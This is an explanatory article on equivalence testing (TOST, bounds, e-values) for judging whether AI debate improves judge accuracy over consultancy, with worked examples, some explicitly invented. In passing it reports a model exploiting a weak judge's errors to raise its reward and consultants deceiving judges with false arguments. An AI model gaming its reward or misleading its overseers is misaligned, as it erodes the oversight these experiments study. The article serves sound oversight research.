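# Equivalence testing for judge accuracy in debate and consultancy experiments

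## Debate, consultancy and the meaning of a null result

In AI safety research, debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. To find out whether debate helps, researchers measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. They compare it with the accuracy of judges who had a simpler kind of help, or none. When the two figures are close, researchers can use equivalence testing, a set of statistical methods that began in pharmaceutical research, to check whether the data support the claim that debate made no difference.

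In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems on tasks where people cannot reliably grade the answers. People can train a system by demonstrating a task, and if they cannot perform it, they can often still grade attempts at it, as with a robot doing a backflip. Grading fails when an answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, but a second system with a reason to point out the flaw might make up for this. In their example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater mentions that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and better again once the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this beforehand and has to follow only one line of argument.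 The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and his co-authors treated whether this is true in any given setting as a question for experiment.

A mistaken report of "no difference" can do as much harm as a mistaken report of success, because a developer who believes that debate adds nothing will reasonably drop it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its solutions got worse. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Training was also slower, partly because only half of each batch went into improving the solutions. When the judges are people, debate also takes hours of reading.

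### One question, three kinds of session

An experiment of this kind needs questions to which the researchers know the answer and the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters in length. The experts could read the story, but the judge could not. Most readers given 45 seconds with the story had got the questions wrong, while all the readers given unlimited time had got them right. In an invented example, the question is why a ship's engineer hid a damaged valve, and the two possible answers are "to protect a crewmate" and "to make the ship turn back".

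In a debate, each of two experts defends one of the answers. They write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns, and the judge can question either of them. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marks as genuine. The judge can therefore trust that a quotation is accurate, but not that it was chosen fairly. If one debater quotes the engineer complaining about the voyage, the other can quote the passage where the engineer finds out who broke the valve. After each round, the judge assigns a probability to each answer, then either stops or accepts a small penalty for another round.

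In a consultancy, the judge sees the same question and the same two answers as in a debate but talks to only one expert, who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge does not know whether it is correct in a given session. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge has the same amount to read per round. No one has a motive to quote evidence against the assigned answer. Michael and his co-authors meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model may learn to sound right instead of being right. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

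The third arrangement is unassisted judging, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but no expert arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive judge, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls it direct question-answering. It shows how accurate judges are when they rely on prior knowledge and guesswork. Human judges in the Khan study reached 60%, although one would expect close to 50% on questions about fictional stories. They reached 78% in consultancy and 88% in debate.

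Accuracy under consultancy needs a little care, since it is an average over two situations:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

If a judge believes every consultant, accuracy is 100% when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% when it argues for the wrong one, which averages to 50%, no better than chance. The average can also hide an unexpected difference between the two cases. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, overall accuracy was about 80%, but judges were right 74% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, apparently because it lied badly.

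The accuracy gain is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under the baseline, in percentage points. In Khan et al.'s experiment with human judges, the gain was 10 points over consultancy and 28 over unassisted judging.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Take an invented experiment with 100 judgments after debates and 100 after consultancies. Judges are right 80 times in the first arm and 70 times in the second, an accuracy gain of 10 points. If the researchers ran the whole thing again with new judges and new questions, the gain might be 4 points, or 15, though nothing about debate had changed. The standard error is the usual size of this variation: the standard deviation of the estimated gain over many imagined repetitions. For two accuracies a₁ and a₂, from n₁ and n₂ judgments, the formula is

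standard error = √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ )

which here gives √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points. The formula assumes that the judgments are independent of one another, which is doubtful as soon as one judge answers several questions.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −1.9 to +21.9 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the procedure. Over many studies whose assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way contain the true value, though any one interval either contains it or does not.

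The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true gain equals a supposed value, normally zero, and every other assumption of the analysis is correct. In the example the gap is 1.64 standard errors and p = 0.10, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard of p below 0.05. This does not mean there is a 10% chance that debate makes no difference, because a probability calculated by supposing no difference cannot also be the probability that the supposition is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians, and found misreadings of this sort in every group.

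The 95% interval and the p-value come from the same calculation. One can test any supposed gain, not only zero, and the interval contains every gain that such a test would not reject at the 0.05 level. It contains both zero and 20 points, which are equally far from the observed gain of 10 points, so testing either one gives p = 0.10. Concluding from this p-value that debate adds nothing is therefore as unjustified as concluding that it adds 20 points.

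### The same difference in a small study and a large one

Two hypothetical studies both find 76% accuracy with debate and 75% with consultancy. In the small study, judges are correct in 38 of 50 judgments with debate and 39 of 52 with consultancy. In the large study, they are correct in 3,800 of 5,000 with debate and 3,750 of 5,000 with consultancy.

The difference is not significant in either study. The small study's p-value is 0.91 and its interval runs from −15.7 to +17.7 points, so debate could greatly reduce or greatly improve judge accuracy. The large study's interval runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points, so debate may well have no effect, and any effect is probably two or three points at most.

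The study with 10,000 judgments has a p-value of 0.24, much lower than that of the study with 102. Anyone who reads a high p-value as evidence of "no difference" would therefore trust the smaller study more. A p-value is near 1 whenever the gap is small relative to the standard error, which can happen because the standard error is large.

Counting non-significant studies does not help either. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with p = 0.10. None is significant on its own, but a standard method of combining them gives p = 0.01. Five non-significant debate experiments could therefore together be fairly good evidence that debate works.

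Statisticians know that a non-significant result does not show the absence of an effect, but researchers often read it that way. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the finding as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. For abstracts in leading economics journals, *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* puts the share that make the mistake at over 72%. The mistake also appears in debate research. Michael and colleagues wrote of "no difference" between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 as the expert, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker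 AI Models Do Not*, took a difference with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3 points as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions.

### A gain, a negligible difference, an inconclusive result

The labels "significant" and "not significant" don't distinguish all the possible outcomes. A better classification also uses the smallest accuracy gain that would change a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that this is 5 points and that a loss of 5 points matters equally. If the whole interval lies above zero, the researchers have found a gain. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the difference is negligible. If the interval contains zero and extends below −5 or above +5, the result is inconclusive, because it rules out neither zero gain nor a difference that matters.

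| Judgments per arm | Debate | Consultancy | Accuracy gain (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | p | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 6.1 | −1.9 to +21.9 | 0.10 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 1.9 | +6.2 to +13.8 | below 0.001 | Gain |
| 50 and 52 | 76% | 75% | 1 | 8.5 | −15.7 to +17.7 | 0.91 | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | 76% | 75% | 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 to +2.7 | 0.24 | Negligible difference |

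*All four studies are invented.*

Three of the four studies have non-significant results, and only one of those three gives any support to the view that debate is not worth having. The other two are inconclusive, which is a reason to collect more data.

A difference can also be real but negligible. In a worked example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online statistics textbook, two groups differ in mood by 0.32 of a scale point, and anything under half a point is too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the difference is both significantly different from zero (p = 0.003) and significantly smaller than half a point (p = 0.048). It is therefore better to call such a difference "negligible" than to say there is none. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*,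 likewise distinguish evidence that an effect is too small to matter from evidence that it is exactly zero. People deciding whether debate is worth using need only the first kind of evidence.

An equivalence test, usually run as two one-sided tests (TOST), assumes at the outset that the difference is large enough to matter. Researchers may call the difference negligible only if their data would be improbable under that assumption. A small or noisy study is therefore usually inconclusive, whereas with an ordinary test its result could be mistaken for a finding of no effect.

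Researchers can conclude that debate does not make judges more accurate only after deciding what to compare it with and how many percentage points of improvement would matter.

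## Choosing the baseline and the smallest gain that matters

The same data can yield quite different accuracy gains, depending on the baseline. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards, a gain of 16.3 points over their earlier answers. The consultancy group finished at 48.75%, so the gain over consultancy is 8.9 points. But the consultancy group had started at 51.25%, so its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Subtracting that change from the debate group's makes the gain 18.8 points. All three figures are legitimate, so researchers should choose which to use before they see the results.

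| Baseline | What the judge has without debate | What "no gain" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One expert arguing for a randomly assigned answer | Hearing two opposed experts works no better than hearing one side at random |
| Two opposed consultants | A case for each answer, with no replies | Rebuttal adds nothing to hearing both sides |
| Open consultancy | One expert arguing for the answer it has chosen | Debate works no better than asking the AI and weighing its explanation |
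| Unassisted judging | The question and the two answers | The experts' arguments do not help at all |
| The judge's own prior answer | The answer the same judge gave beforehand | Reading the debate corrected no more mistakes than it caused |

### Consultancy: easy or demanding

The benchmark for debate between people comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

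Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that finding debate better than consultancy is close to a truism, because always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate ahead of consultancy on all nine tasks they studied with AI models as judges, but still thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if debate had clearly beaten judges who answered alone, or had matched judges who could read the source text, but they saw neither result.

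In other ways consultancy is hard to beat. It raised accuracy from 60% to 78% in the human experiment by Khan and colleagues, so most of the possible improvement came before a second expert was added. Consultancy is even harder to beat when the consultant lies badly, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

Whether the baseline is fair depends on the question. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) criticised the random assignment, and one of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments explained the choice in a reply. If a model picks the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who simply agrees with it scores 90% without supervising anything, and that score doesn't measure what the judge learned from the conversation. With a 50/50 assignment, judges start with equally little information in consultancy and in debate, so any difference in accuracy comes from the sessions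 themselves. The researcher added that nobody meant 50/50 consultancy as a practical way to get answers. Ordinary models are not wrong half the time, so 50/50 consultancy is too easy a baseline for someone deciding whether to replace ordinary use of an AI model with debate.

The criticism also matters much less for null results than for positive ones. A weak baseline should be easy to beat, so if debate really gives no more than a point or two over hearing one side at random, that counts seriously against debate. A gain that small over a strong baseline may still be a large improvement on what people do now.

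Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would replace judge accuracy altogether. Their agent score difference compares how far the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer with how far the judge believes one that argues for the false answer:

agent score difference = log(belief in the AI when it argues for the truth) − log(belief in the AI when it argues for the falsehood)

If a judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. In a debate between identical debaters who write at the same time, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so a judge who gives the truth 0.8 gives the falsehood 0.2, and the difference is 1.39. This difference measures how much an AI gains by being truthful, which matters if the judge's verdicts are used as a training signal. In a small demonstration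 on 100 arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored highest and consultancy scored below a judge who answered alone. A researcher who adopts this measure needs to set bounds in its own units, because bounds set in percentage points can't be reused.

### Two consultants, or one who chooses

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested these differences separately, using a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's case. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the two cases in separate sessions and the researchers average the results. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary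 consultancy and debate, so rebuttal accounted for the smaller part of debate's advantage.

This also affects the bounds. If human judges behaved the same way, and debate's lead over ordinary consultancy were 10 points, its lead over two opposed consultants would be below 5. The effect of rebuttal would then count as negligible almost by definition under a 5-point bound, even though that bound is sensible for comparisons with ordinary consultancy.

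Roger argues that researchers should use open consultancy, in which the expert picks its side. If training rewards the expert for convincing the judge, and true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, then even an expert with bad intentions does best by choosing the truth. Roger gives a toy model in which debate does worse than open consultancy. In the model, the true case is only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reactions vary widely and unpredictably, so the outcome of a debate is close to random. The open consultant cannot predict the judge's reaction either, so its best choice is always the true answer. A commenter objected that the model treats an argument's power to convince as the same under every protocol. For example, a plausible argument that √3 is rational may well persuade a judge until an opponent answers it.

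When the expert is usually right, debate has to beat simple deference to the expert. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a rule under which the judge always believes the AI. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this rule would outscore most debates with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a realistic version with 192 people and questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong.

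Two real effects can therefore cancel out, leaving an overall gain of zero. If debate raised accuracy from 40% to 55% on the quarter of questions where the AI is wrong, and lowered it from 90% to 85% on the rest, the gain would be ¼ × 15 − ¾ × 5 = 0 points. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that judges did much better in open debate than in open consultancy when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, and slightly worse when it had chosen the right one. Anyone using this baseline should decide in advance whether the smallest gain that matters applies to all questions or only to those where the AI is wrong. The second seems to me the more natural choice for oversight, but it leaves far fewer judgments to analyse.

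### The judge alone

Unassisted judging is easy to beat when the experts can read a text that the judge cannot, because even one honest quotation gives the judge new information. It is harder to beat when everyone sees the same material, as with a mathematics problem, because the arguments may only confuse a judge who could have worked out the answer. Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate on tasks of this second kind. Some researchers use more than one baseline. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a source of training labels, compares it with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer.

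Assisted and unassisted judges should at least answer the same questions. In Khan and colleagues, the 60% accuracy for unassisted judges comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while the 78% and 88% for assisted judges come from 47 other questions. Some of the 28-point gain over unassisted judging could therefore reflect easier questions.

Comparing judges with their own earlier answers avoids this problem and removes differences between people from the comparison. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people about COVID-19 claims before and after a session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so debate's gain is 6.9 points over prior answers and 10.1 points over consultancy.

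However, judges' accuracy can rise between their first and second answers even if they learn nothing. The debate group in Carro and colleagues began at 41.3%, below chance. If those judges had forgotten their earlier beliefs and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, a gain of 8.7 points. A comparison group that answers twice without reading a debate would show how much of the change comes from causes like this.

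### Four ways to set the bounds

The upper equivalence bound is the smallest gain that matters, and the lower bound is the smallest loss that matters. The two bounds can be different distances from zero. A developer deciding whether to adopt debate mainly needs the upper bound.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes several ways to choose a bound. Medical researchers can ask patients whether they feel a little better and use the average improvement among those who say yes, but this doesn't work for judges, who cannot feel a five-point gain in accuracy. Four other methods are suitable, and the table applies them to the human results of Khan and colleagues. Judges were 60% accurate unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate, while people who could read the text were at least 89% accurate. The consultancy and debate figures come from 953 judgments by 21 judges, and accuracy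 with debate was the same whether or not the judge could ask questions.

| Method | Calculation | Upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the earlier gain over consultancy | ½ × (88 − 78) | 5 |
| A tenth of the gap between unaided and informed readers | (89 − 60) ÷ 10 | 2.9 |
| Cost of a session, at invented prices | $6 ÷ $100 | 6 |
| Gain that the earlier study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 1.53 × 2.4 | 3.7 |

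The simplest choice for the smallest gain that matters is half the earlier gain. A new form of debate that adds less than 5 points has lost most of the benefit that made debate interesting. The 10-point gain in Michael and colleagues leads to the same 5-point bound, but its standard error is about 5.4 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0 to 20, so half the true gain could be anything from 0 to 10. Published gains also tend to be too large, because a small study usually reaches significance only when it overestimates the effect.

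The second method adapts the bound to the task. Khan and colleagues report a measure called performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (informed accuracy − unaided accuracy)

For their human judges this comes to 18/29, or 62%, with consultancy and 28/29, or 97%, with debate. A bound of a tenth of the gap is 2.9 points here, but it would be 1 point on a task where unaided judges reach 80% and informed ones 90%. The result depends on the figure for informed readers, and 89% is a low estimate because it comes from a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues estimated 92.5% for similar questions. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers to each question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy with debate rose to between 95% and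 98%. If informed readers would reach 98%, a tenth of the gap would be 3.8 points.

Whatever method researchers use to set the bound, they should compare it with the room for improvement. Judges who start at 78% can gain only 11 points before they match informed readers at 89%, so a bound of 10 points excludes almost none of the possible gains. If a form of debate raised judges' accuracy to 87%, the gain would count as negligible even though it closed nine of those 11 points.

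The third method divides the extra cost per question by the value of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. In the textbook chapter's example, people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, so a $20 treatment has to prevent at least half a day of it to be worth its price. Khan and colleagues used over 1,000 hours of judges' time for 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. If a debate takes nine minutes longer than answering alone and a judge costs $40 an hour, the extra cost is $6 per question. If a corrected answer is worth $100, debate has to raise accuracy by 6 percentage points to cover that cost. At $1,000 per corrected answer, 0.6 points is enough, and at $20, debate would need 30 points, which is more than Khan and colleagues found.

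Debate can cost less than consultancy. In the human sessions of Michael and colleagues, debates were only 68% as long as consultancies, which saved the judge time. If the second expert is an inexpensive AI, debate would be worth using even with no gain in accuracy, so only the lower bound matters. The money might also be spent on more judges instead of on debate. Under the protocols that Khan and colleagues tested, pooling judges raised accuracy by up to 10 points, about as much as switching from consultancy to debate.

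The last method is Simonsohn's "small telescopes". If an astronomer reports a planet and a larger telescope finds nothing there, the first report is in doubt, even though some smaller planet might exist. The method sets the bound at the effect that would have given the earlier study a one-in-three chance of a significant result. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, that is 1.53 standard errors. If the 953 judgments in Khan et al. divide about equally between debate and consultancy and are independent, the standard error is 2.4 points and the bound is 3.7 points. The bound for Michael et al. is about 8 points.

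A less precise earlier study therefore gives a wider bound. A new experiment that rules out a gain of 8 points casts doubt on the evidence from the earlier one, but a gain of 7 points might still be well worth having. The method suits replications, which test whether an earlier finding holds up, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should use debate.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

With a bound in percentage points, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, but with a bound on the odds ratio, the second rise counts as larger. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. They go from 1.5 to 1.86 in the first case, a ratio of 1.24, and from 9 to 19 in the second, a ratio of 2.11. The first rise cuts judges' mistakes by an eighth, and the second cuts them by half.

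A fixed odds ratio therefore allows a smaller difference in percentage points as baseline accuracy rises. A bound of 1.24 corresponds to 5 points at 60%, 3.4 points at 78% and 1.8 points at 90%. Odds ratios are useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty. Points are the better unit when each wrong answer does equal harm, because five more correct answers in a hundred then prevent the same amount of harm at any baseline.

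Researchers can easily make this choice without noticing. Many analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which produces odds ratios, so they have to assume a baseline accuracy to convert a bound in points. If the assumed baseline is 78%, a five-point gain is an odds ratio of 1.38. If consultancy judges turn out to be 85% accurate, the same ratio allows a gain of only 3.6 points. The study plan should state which unit takes priority. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* also advises against bounds in standard deviations, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same data they are testing.

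### Are the bounds arbitrary?

The choice of equivalence bound is to some extent arbitrary. Four methods applied to one study gave bounds from 2.9 to 6 points, and no argument will show that 5 is right rather than 4. Koobs and Koning (2026) say in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers can rarely justify a bound objectively.

Researchers who state no bound and read a non-significant result as "no difference" are treating every observed gain too small to reach significance as negligible. In a study the size of Michael et al., that includes gains of up to about 10 points. The sample size then sets the bound, and nobody has to defend it. If researchers state a bound, others can dispute it, and a reader who prefers a bound of 3 points to one of 5 can compare the published interval with 3.

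The exact choice often makes no difference. An interval from −0.7 to +2.7 points lies within every bound in the table, if losses matter as much as gains, and one from −15.7 to +17.7 lies within none. The choice matters for results in between, which is also where researchers will be most tempted to adjust it.

### Choosing a bound after seeing the data

Suppose researchers plan a bound of 5 points and find an interval from −2 to +7. The result is inconclusive, but if they then decide that a difference must reach 8 points to matter, they can report a negligible difference. They could do the same with any interval, so the test no longer limits how often they falsely claim equivalence. Drug regulators therefore expect companies to fix and justify the bound in advance.

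Koobs and Koning propose reporting the smallest bound that the data support instead of running the test. With one-sided 95% confidence, this bound is the observed gain plus 1.645 standard errors. For the two hypothetical studies that both found 76% accuracy with debate and 75% with consultancy, the bound is 2.4 points with 5,000 judgments per arm and 15 points with about 50 per arm.

Earlier statisticians had considered reporting such a figure and warned against relying on it. Campbell and Gustafson (2021) pointed out that a test against a bound taken from the data succeeds by construction. Ng (2003) argued that an identical repeat of the experiment would pass the same test only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the figure should be judged by how useful it is for decisions. If a developer drops debate because of the larger study, the loss is below 2.4 correct answers per hundred,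 with 95% confidence, and this bound doesn't depend on what anyone considers negligible. A yes-or-no test at 5 points is appropriate only when the loss depends solely on whether the gain is above or below 5.

The 95% still has to be fixed in advance. Researchers could otherwise compute limits for many confidence levels and pick the one they liked, and the stated error rate would no longer hold. To allow a free choice, Koobs and Koning use e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 over repeated experiments if the hypothesis under test is true, so a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time. For a roughly normal estimate, a simple e-value against the hypothesis that the true gain is at least Δ is

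e(Δ) = exp( λ(Δ − observed gain)/standard error − λ²/2 )

where the researchers fix λ beforehand. For an error level α, the limit is the smallest Δ at which e(Δ) reaches 1/α. Plotting these limits for all levels gives an equivalence curve. Researchers may look at the whole curve before choosing a level, and the true error rate divided by the chosen level will still average at most 1. With λ = 2.45, the larger hypothetical study gives these limits:

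| Error level | Limit if the level was fixed in advance (points) | Limit from the equivalence curve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Leaving the choice until later loosens the bound by between 0.7 and 0.9 points here. Koobs and Koning derive more refined e-values than this one. Researchers can also multiply e-values from independent studies, so several small debate experiments could together support a bound that none could support alone.

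Neither kind of limit shows whether a gain of 2.4 or 3.1 points is worth having. Researchers who want to call a gain negligible still need a bound, and they should record it and the baseline before the first session.

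## Running two one-sided tests on judge accuracy

When Michael and colleagues replaced the experts with GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The researchers report "no difference" in their introduction, but in their results they more carefully call the two accuracies "similar" and say they did not detect a significant difference. Two one-sided tests can show how far the data support these claims.

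The published percentages are rounded, but only 68 right answers out of 87 and 61 out of 76 fit them. The split between honest and dishonest consultancies, 74% and 87%, agrees: it matches 28 and 33 right answers out of 38 each, which add up to 61. The accuracy gain is therefore 78.2 − 80.3 = −2.1 points, and the standard error is

√( 0.782 × 0.218/87 + 0.803 × 0.197/76 ) = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

An ordinary test of zero gain gives p = 0.74, and the 95% interval runs from −14.6 to +10.4 points. The same judges and stories appear more than once in these data, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

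### A test from the drug industry

The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers the same dose to the bloodstream as the brand-name version. A company could get a non-significant difference simply by testing very few people, so for a time the usual remedy was the "power approach", which accepted a non-significant difference as equivalence if the study was large enough to have a good chance, typically 80%, of detecting a 20% difference. The statisticians W. J. Westlake and Donald Schuirmann developed the procedure that replaced it. The underlying idea dates back to at least 1954, when Hodges and Lehmann suggested testing whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest.

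*On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (Li, Sinks and colleagues, 2023) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's rule. Researchers give volunteers both versions of the drug, measure the total amount and the peak concentration in the blood, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two averages. The drugs count as equivalent if the interval lies between 80% and 125%. Because 0.8 is 1 divided by 1.25, the rule allows the same relative difference whichever drug is stronger. For judge accuracy, a difference in percentage points replaces the ratio, and bounds such as −10 and +10 points replace 80% and 125%.

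### Two hypotheses to reject

Call the lower equivalence bound L and the upper one U. To claim equivalence, researchers have to reject the hypothesis that the true gain is L or less, which would mean that debate does enough harm to matter. They also have to reject the hypothesis that the true gain is U or more, which would mean that debate helps enough to matter. Each hypothesis has its own test statistic:

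lower test: z_L = (observed gain − L) / standard error

upper test: z_U = (observed gain − U) / standard error

An ordinary test divides the observed gain itself by the standard error, so the only new step is to subtract a bound first. At the 5% level, the lower test passes if z_L is above 1.645 and the upper test passes if z_U is below −1.645. For GPT-4 with bounds of ±10 points, the calculation is

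z_L = (−2.1 + 10) / 6.36 = 1.24, so p = 0.11

z_U = (−2.1 − 10) / 6.36 = −1.90, so p = 0.03.

The upper test passes, but the lower test fails. Both have to pass to show equivalence, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two, 0.11, and researchers usually report only that one. The data do not rule out that debating lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 points or more.

Ten points is already a generous equivalence bound, because it equals the whole gain that Michael and colleagues found with human experts. A bound set at half that gain would be 5 points, and the "small telescopes" method gives a bound of about 8.

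| Bounds (points) | p, lower test | p, upper test | What the data rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 0.32 | 0.13 | Neither a loss nor a gain of this size |
| ±8 | 0.18 | 0.056 | Neither a loss nor a gain of this size |
| ±10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | A gain of 10 points or more |
| ±13 | 0.04 | 0.009 | A gain or a loss of 13 points or more |

To call the two methods equivalent on this evidence, one would have to regard a difference of almost 13 points as negligible.

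With a standard error of 6.36 points, no observed difference could have passed at ±10. The most favorable result is a difference of exactly zero, because any other difference lies closer to one of the bounds and raises the p-value of one of the two tests. At zero, each test statistic would have been 10/6.36 = 1.57 in size, which gives p = 0.058, above the 0.05 threshold. The standard error has to be below 10/1.645 = 6.1 points before a difference of zero can pass, and well below that before a realistic result can.

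It may seem unfair that a study can be unable to pass whatever it finds, and a more powerful test does exist. Romano (2005), in *Optimal Testing of Equivalence Hypotheses*, derives the best possible test for a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error and bounds of ±Δ. It declares equivalence when the observed difference is smaller in size than C, where C solves

Φ( (C − Δ)/standard error ) − Φ( (−C − Δ)/standard error ) = 0.05

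and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the GPT-4 data and bounds of ±10, C is 1.4 points. The observed difference of 2.1 points is larger than that, so this test fails too, with p = 0.08.

The drawback of the extra power is that even a study with almost no information passes Romano's test about 5% of the time, although its confidence interval extends far beyond both bounds. Such a study never passes TOST. When the standard error is small compared with the bounds, the two tests give practically the same answer, so there is little reason to give up TOST, which is simpler.

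### Why a 90% interval gives a 5% test

The lower test passes when the observed gain minus 1.645 standard errors is above L. The upper test passes when the observed gain plus 1.645 standard errors is below U. These two calculated values are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole interval lies between L and U. For GPT-4, the interval runs from −12.6 to +8.4 points, so with bounds of −10 and +10 the upper test passes and the lower test fails.

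Requiring the 90% interval to fit inside the bounds is as strict as running each one-sided test at 5%, because the interval leaves out 5% at each end and each test uses only one end. Requiring the 95% interval to fit would mean running each test at 2.5%. For any other error rate, the interval's percentage should be 100 minus twice that rate, for example 98% for tests at 1%.

Li and colleagues point out that a 90% interval can replace the two tests only if it leaves out 5% at each end. An interval that left out 1% below and 9% above would still be a 90% interval, but a researcher who used it would wrongly dismiss a meaningful gain up to 9% of the time. Equal shares do not require bounds at equal distances from zero, although Li and colleagues suggest they do. Each test has a 5% error rate wherever its bound is, so a developer who cares about losses of 2 points and gains of 6 can use −2 and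 +6 with an ordinary 90% interval.

The same paper also reconciles TOST with the usual 95% confidence level. Extending the 90% interval to include zero, where necessary, gives an interval that contains the true difference at least 95% of the time. When the true gain is positive, for example, the extended interval can miss it only by ending too low, which happens 5% of the time. The GPT-4 interval already includes zero, so it needs no extension.

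### One pair of tests, or many

Researchers can run both TOST tests at the 5% level. They normally have to make each test stricter when they run several, because every test adds another chance of a false finding, but in TOST they claim equivalence only if both tests pass. Suppose debate improves accuracy by U or more. A researcher can then wrongly claim equivalence only if the upper test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to pass as well can only reduce that risk. The same argument applies to the lower test if debate reduces accuracy by L or more. Debate cannot do both, so the overall risk of a false claim is at most 5%.

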